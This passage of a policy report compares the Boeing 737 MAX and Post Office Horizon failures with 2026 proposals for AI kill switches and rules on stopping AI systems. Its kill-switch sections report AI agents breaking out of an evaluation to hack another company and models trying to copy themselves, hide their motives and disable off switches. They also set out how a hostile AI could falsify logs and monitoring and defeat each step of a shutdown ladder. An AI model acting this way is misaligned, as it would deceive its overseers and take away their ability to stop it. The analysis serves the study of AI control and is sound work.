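The FAA had arguments for its decision. Ali Bahrami, its head of safety, told the House committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them in many other situations. The directive was only an interim measure, and work on the software had started immediately. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports that the FAA also considered how quickly Boeing could change the design. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, told Congress that the agency hadn't known the root cause of the first crash.

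Dickson's argument is weak, because he later stated in written answers that the FAA knew after the crash that a bad sensor had triggered MCAS, and had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive. Bahrami's argument is better, because all aircraft depend on their pilots to some extent. But pilots practise for most emergencies, and nobody had tested whether ordinary crews could handle this one with only the directive to prepare them.

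The repair also took much longer than Boeing or the FAA had planned. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots to expect it in perhaps six weeks. The FAA allowed seven months. It approved the redesigned aircraft on 18 November 2020, almost two years after the official's forecast. By then investigators had identified seven safety issues, and Boeing had redesigned the software to use two flight computers at once, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

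Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. The FAA had not limited how many aircraft could fly with the fault or set a date for grounding them if the repair was late. Airlines' minimum equipment lists set repair deadlines even for much smaller defects.

After the second crash, many other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA, which waited three days until satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* reports that some FAA engineers had suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The December assumptions would have put the chance under 1%. FAA officials didn't act on the engineers' figure because it wasn't based on detailed flight data and managers hadn't reviewed it. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’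 From 737 Max* describes the delay as an attempt to get better data, not a decision to override internal recommendations.

The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months. This was very expensive, but airlines managed without the aircraft, so it was probably never indispensable in this report's sense.

### How Horizon's errors became thefts

Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu has supplied since 1999, records each branch's transactions and calculates how much cash the branch should have. Suppose a customer deposits £500 and Horizon records the deposit twice. Horizon then calculates that the till should hold £1,000 when it holds £500, so £500 appears to be missing.

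The sub-postmasters who run most branches are independent business people, and the Post Office held them responsible for such shortfalls. Many paid with their own money. The Post Office also prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Newswav's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software* reports that around 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives.

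Horizon could do this much damage while working correctly almost everywhere. If one in 200 of 12,000 branches had a serious false shortfall each year, 60 sub-postmasters would be wrongly suspected annually, or 960 over 16 years. The other 99.5% of branches would have no complaint in a typical year, and the Post Office could cite them as evidence that the system worked.

The Post Office also maintained for years that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts. If that had been true, the cause of a shortfall would almost certainly have been inside the branch. But Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, as the High Court confirmed in 2019 after a group of sub-postmasters sued.

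The criminal courts made Horizon even harder to challenge. In England and Wales, they presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The presumption is a reasonable way to save time with a device like an office clock, but most of the evidence against Horizon was in error records that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. A sub-postmaster needed those records to rebut the presumption, and had trouble getting them without first showing that something was wrong.

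Each conviction probably made the next sub-postmaster harder to believe. If an operator blames the user for every unexplained failure, the system's record will stay clean however many errors it makes, and any calculation based on that record will be worthless.

### Why Horizon is still running

The Post Office knew by the end of the litigation in 2019 that it had to replace Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. Six years later, thousands of branches still used the system, and it still produced discrepancies in their accounts.

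Horizon remains under contract in late 2026. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Post Office confirmed that it was paying Fujitsu £41 million for the year to 31 March 2027. It said in its notice of the extension that it may need another six to twelve months. The London Economic, citing the BBC, reported that the arrangement could last until 2028, with new software still a "long way off".

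The Post Office had tried to build its own replacement for Horizon. It planned to finish by March 2024 for £200 million, but dropped the project after the expected cost rose to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. It now wants a different supplier to take over Horizon while someone develops a new system. It expected to choose that supplier by July 2026, but in mid-June Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reported that part of the replacement contract was still unsigned.

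Dependence on the supplier made this harder. Jason Coyne, an IT expert who was among the first to identify Horizon's flaws, called it "utter madness" for the Post Office to rely on a system it didn't fully own. The Post Office bought some of the software rights only in 2023. Asian Trader reports that it has spent more than £600 million extending the Horizon contract since it began looking for new suppliers in 2012. That is three times the original budget for the replacement, although the Post Office would have had to pay someone to run its branch system anyway.

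The main safeguard today is that the Post Office no longer prosecutes sub-postmasters over Horizon shortfalls. Sub-postmasters can also dispute discrepancies. These changes limit the harm from errors without making them less likely, much as a firewall limits the harm from an old scanner's flaws without fixing them.

They may not protect sub-postmasters well from smaller losses. The public inquiry into the scandal commissioned a YouGov survey, published in 2024, in which more than half of the sub-postmasters who replied said they had seen an unexplained discrepancy in the previous year. Many had covered shortfalls with their own money. People with problems may have been more likely to reply, and some discrepancies may have been ordinary mistakes at the counter, so the survey can't establish how often Horizon itself is wrong. But it suggests that many sub-postmasters still pay for errors they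 can't explain.

A better safeguard would be to make the Post Office cover each disputed shortfall until it has found the cause. It would then lose money whenever it failed to investigate. An independent record of each branch's transactions, which neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office could alter, would help settle disputes.

### Who pays while the system runs

Under the break-even rule, the operator of a suspect system compares the harm the system does with the cost of stopping it. Horizon's false shortfalls cost the Post Office very little at first. If a sub-postmaster repaid £500 that had never been missing, the Post Office was £500 better off. Replacing Horizon would have cost hundreds of millions of pounds, so the Post Office had hardly any reason to stop using it, judging only by its own finances.

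The compensation costs came much later, and taxpayers are paying most of them. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026), written for the Press Association, reports that the government had settled 87% of claims by October 2026, at a cost of more than £1.7 billion. Fujitsu's contribution was still in dispute that year. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reports that a committee of MPs urged the company to make an interim payment immediately.

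Boeing had more to lose from another accident than the Post Office had from another false shortfall. But passengers and crews bore the greatest risk, and in January 2019 they had even less chance to object, because the FAA hadn't published its estimate of 15 crashes without a repair. Pilots could at least have asked for training if they had seen the assumption about their reactions.

In both cases the people who were supposed to catch the system's errors were also blamed for them. When Bahrami and other FAA officials briefed the House committee's leaders in February 2019, they described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off" and, by the committee's account, still concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. The Post Office blamed sub-postmasters for far longer and on much less evidence. Pilots' errors can contribute to a crash, but if the pilots are the safeguard, their errors are evidence that the safeguard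 is failing.

An operator of a suspect AI model could make the same mistake with its reviewers. If a nurse approves a wrong risk score, the hospital should count that as a failure of both the model and the review. It should also let the people harmed by errors report them to someone who can restrict the model and whose budget doesn't depend on keeping it.

### What hindsight does to these cases

Warnings look much clearer after a crash than they did at the time. Jacobsen (2024) told the US Senate in *Jacobsen Testimony* that the MAX's serious design flaw was "immediately obvious" to him from the Lion Air flight data. His account deserves weight because he was an FAA engineer who saw the data soon after the crash. But he gave it more than five years later, and engineers who saw nothing alarming in the same data had little reason to testify.

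A bad outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was bad. If the chance of a crash before July 2019 really had been 2.5%, the FAA would very probably have got through the repair period without one. The fairest criticism is that the FAA could have tested its assumption in December 2018 by putting a few dozen ordinary crews in simulators, giving them only the directive and triggering the fault without warning. If 10 of 30 had failed, it would have known within weeks that the assumption was badly wrong.

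The choice of cases creates a separate bias. Suppose regulators allow 100 defective designs to keep operating, each with a 2% chance of disaster before its repair. About two will end in disaster and lead to detailed official inquiries. Anyone who studies only those inquiries will conclude that running a defective system nearly always ends badly, even though about 98 of the 100 designs caused no disaster.

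The Boeing 787 also stayed in service with a known fault, but without a disaster. In 2015 the FAA announced that a 787 left switched on for 248 days could lose all its main electrical power. A counter in the generator control software would overflow, and the controls could all shut down together, which is a common-mode failure. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on again at least every 120 days while Boeing prepared new software, and no 787 is known to have lost power in flight this way. Airbus A350s had a similar fault in some of their electronics, and in 2017 European regulators told airlines to restart the affected aircraft before they reached 149 hours of continuous power.

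The 787's interim measure was far better than the one for the MAX. Engineers knew exactly what caused the fault, and mechanics could prevent it on the ground, with more than four months' leeway if they were late. Nobody had to recognise an unfamiliar emergency in seconds. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be a fault with a known trigger that the operator can block, such as a type of document that makes the model fail.

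The FAA has also shown that it can ground aircraft first and investigate afterwards. In January 2024, it grounded 171 aircraft within hours of an incident on a 737-9 MAX over Portland. It also approved an inspection that would let each one return to service, as it announced later that month.

Another MAX defect is still awaiting a permanent repair. A device meant to protect the engine can let smoke into the cockpit or cabin, as happened in 2023. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general wants the FAA to warn pilots and make sure airlines train them to handle smoke. Flight simulators didn't reproduce the problem adequately, and Boeing was still delivering aircraft that would need the repair.

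## Laws and surveys on who can stop an AI system

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because American law gives it authority over the country's airliners. In 2026, politicians in Washington, California and London proposed off switches, which they usually called kill switches, for advanced AI models. Such a switch could protect an operator from a dangerous model, but could also cut off a service the operator can't do without.

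### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would impose duties on companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

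The hospital's sepsis model almost certainly cost far less to develop, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The hospital's booking agent might run on a model that the bill does cover, but the supplier would have the duties, not the hospital.

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk
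- shut the model down

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would also require companies to be able to throttle (slow down) a model. The bill's text only tells the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to consider requiring gradual measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version, so DHS could decide to require none of them. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

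Switching to a backup or earlier version would help operators most, because it keeps the service running after the model stops. The bill would also, oddly, give DHS 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down.

### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) write that kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Lieu and Moran bill is fairly clear about who decides, since DHS could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

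The bill is less clear about the evidence DHS would need. DHS would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means that a model had done one of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- acted in a way nobody intended, and so killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage
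- pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The last item could cover a great deal, perhaps even the fairly harmless leak by OpenAI's long-running model. But DHS probably couldn't act on suspicion alone that a model contained a logic bomb, because nothing would have happened yet.

Another difficulty is whether the bill's exception for testing would cover the attack that supporters cite. They present the bill as a response to OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, but MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* acknowledges that the agents did this during an internal evaluation. OpenAI could have argued that the attack was part of a structured test, and DHS could have replied that the test ended when the agents broke out of containment. The bill doesn't settle this, perhaps because its text is dated 13 July, the week before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

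DHS could order anything from suspending one account to shutting down the whole model, as long as the action was proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and if DHS didn't answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to court.

The bill gives the company's customers no right of appeal and requires the company to notify them only "to the extent practicable". A request can take a week. If the hospital lost its booking agent for that long, it would build up more than 9,000 unfinished actions at the rate in the earlier example. A better bill would let operators of essential services ask for a short delay or for continued access with limits.

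A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, nearly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the fine for a while.

Supporters mostly reply that the danger already exists. In August, Lieu argued that Congress had to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group MacKenzie writes for, calls the bill a commonsense safeguard. These are good reasons to want some power to stop a model, but they don't resolve the uncertainty about evidence or help the customers.

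### The other proposals

Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a simpler rule, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it, so the Senate did not vote on the bill's merits.

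Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection is reasonable for a rule covering all AI, but a threshold like Lieu and Moran's would exempt most medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, and Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Kennedy sees "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything about AI.

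That same day, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. Two more House bills still followed the Lieu and Moran bill, and McEachran (2026) describes both in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents. The second bill, of 24 September, has the same name as Kennedy's.

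Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on 18 September. According to its title, the order will speed up independent oversight and make progress towards creating a kill switch, which suggests that it starts work on a switch without yet requiring one. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order but generally needs a new law to impose duties on companies.

*Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 3 September that a House of Lords committee had called for such a switch as a "vital safety net". The British government had refused by 14 September. The headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument that American superintelligences would overwhelm Britain anyway. A British switch couldn't stop a model running in America, but it could cut off British users.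 That would protect them from the model but also leave them without it.

| Proposal | Who could use the switch | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's bill | the company, or DHS by order after an incident | in a House committee |
| Kennedy's bill | the company | blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Newsom's order | not settled by its title | issued on 18 September |
| Lords committee's call | not settled by the reports | refused by the government |

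The Lieu and Moran bill is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its status comes from a legislative tracker, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so if this one hasn't passed by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The American government may not need these bills to stop an AI system. It had already forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, under a directive that gave customers even less protection than the Lieu and Moran bill would.

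### Whether anyone could carry out the order

A power to order a shutdown is useful only if someone can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that people can intervene at many levels, from a single chip or internet address to an entire data centre. A different organisation may control each level, not necessarily the model's developer. Officials therefore need to know where the trouble is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to confirm that it worked.

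Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the options as a ladder, starting with the least disruptive:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | developer or operator | the AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | developer or cloud company | the AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
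| Shut down the model | developer | copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | data centre operator | the operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | internet and data centre companies | someone misses a connection |
| Cut the electricity | power company or government | backup power keeps the computers running |

One paper's main conclusion is that American authorities couldn't lawfully cut power to a data centre quickly enough to stop an AI system. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. If a company refuses to act, a court order is more realistic than cutting the power, but it takes time.

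Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that the Lieu and Moran bill would handle badly. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, and gives the firm false logs. The firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. The model's developer might be covered, but it has no control over the adapted agent, so DHS could send an order to a company that can't carry it out.

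The steps on the ladder can also fail together. A capable hostile system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring and take over the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures would coincide because the system was trying to cause them all, rather than by chance.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable off switches. Cutting the power in one place is unlikely to stop an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it.

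Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the bill in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), arguing that good science fiction makes for bad policy. They imagine a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. A switch that needed those passwords would be useless. This is a reason for a company to keep at least one switch that the model can't reach, rather than to have none.

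A hospital can disconnect an ordinary faulty model, so these problems hardly affect the hospital. Its difficulty is deciding what to do afterwards, which the laws on waivers and exit plans address more directly.

### When an American agency may keep using AI that breaks the rules

US federal agencies must safely stop using any "high-impact" AI system that doesn't comply with a set of minimum practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. The rule comes from Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

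An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer has to conclude in writing, after assessing the risks of that system in its setting, that following the practice would either

- increase risks to safety or rights overall, or
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.

The first ground is close to the break-even rule, because the officer has to compare the risks of following the practice with those of waiving it. Under the second, the officer considers only what the agency would lose, and so could grant a waiver for a system that does more harm to the public than stopping it would do to the agency. As with the Post Office, the organisation that decides doesn't suffer most of the harm.

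The chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to keep the system, whereas the Pentagon's exemptions from the Claude ban needed approval from outside the unit. Like the scanner's firewall exceptions, waivers would be safer with an expiry date. M-25-21 doesn't apply to national security systems, so it wouldn't have governed Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### European duties to interrupt, suspend and leave

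The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk AI system between its supplier and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

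These duties could conflict with patients' safety when a system is indispensable. Halting the sepsis model is safe only if nurses take over the screening. Article 26 doesn't include an American-style waiver for critical operations.

European product law leaves some room for judgement, because it counts a product as presenting a risk only if the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A hospital could argue that its model stays within that limit as long as nurses also screen the most vulnerable patients by hand. Its case would be stronger if it had agreed this with the authorities before the model's alerts started coming late.

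The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

European financial law regulates firms' dependence on technology rather than the technology's dangers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and similar firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and work, and test the plan sufficiently.

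This is the most useful of these laws for an operator because it requires the firm to prepare before it has any reason to distrust the supplier. The Pentagon had not prepared in this way with Claude.

The law also requires contracts for these services to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. This helps when a supplier is failing slowly or raising its prices. It wouldn't have helped when Fable 5 disappeared within hours, because a supplier can't keep providing a service that its government has ordered it to stop. And if the firm suspects sabotage, it may not want to depend on the supplier for another six months. An exit plan should therefore also cover an exit without notice.

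### What surveys and published plans can establish

Opinion polls help explain why politicians want kill switches. In a September poll that Frazier cites, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development. The poll doesn't show whether any organisation could stop the AI it uses.

Researchers can ask organisations how fast they could stop an AI system, but the answers are hard to interpret. A hospital's technology manager might answer "five minutes" because cancelling the booking agent's password takes that long. In a real incident, staff might need two hours to notice the problem, another hour to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent, and an hour to confirm that nothing was still running, for a total of about four hours. An agent working around the clock at 2,000 actions a day would complete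 more than 330 actions in that time.

An answer of "don't know" is probably more reliable than a claim to know, because people have little reason to pretend not to know. It may still mean that the survey reached the wrong person. Researchers would learn more by asking when the organisation last stopped the system, how long that took and which services were disrupted, because those answers can be checked, while an answer about what the organisation could do is a guess.

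Inspection results can differ greatly from what organisations believe about themselves. Before WannaCry, 88 hospital trusts failed NHS Digital's inspections, and it is hard to imagine that all of them would have failed themselves on a questionnaire.

AI companies' published plans for a model that goes out of control have similar limits. A reviewer can check whether a plan specifies who decides on a shutdown, what evidence would trigger it and how customers would find out, but not whether the off switch works or whether managers would use it on a profitable model. A company that knows reviewers will score its plan may also write it to satisfy them. Reviewers may also underrate a company that keeps a good plan private so that attackers, or its own models, can't study it.

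Actual shutdowns are better evidence than a company's promises. Simon Willison's script, for example, timed the withdrawal of Fable 5 from outside Anthropic. Companies could hold announced drills on one region or one older model and let customers time them the same way. A drill would measure only how fast the company can stop a model that isn't resisting, but that figure would still be useful to a hospital.
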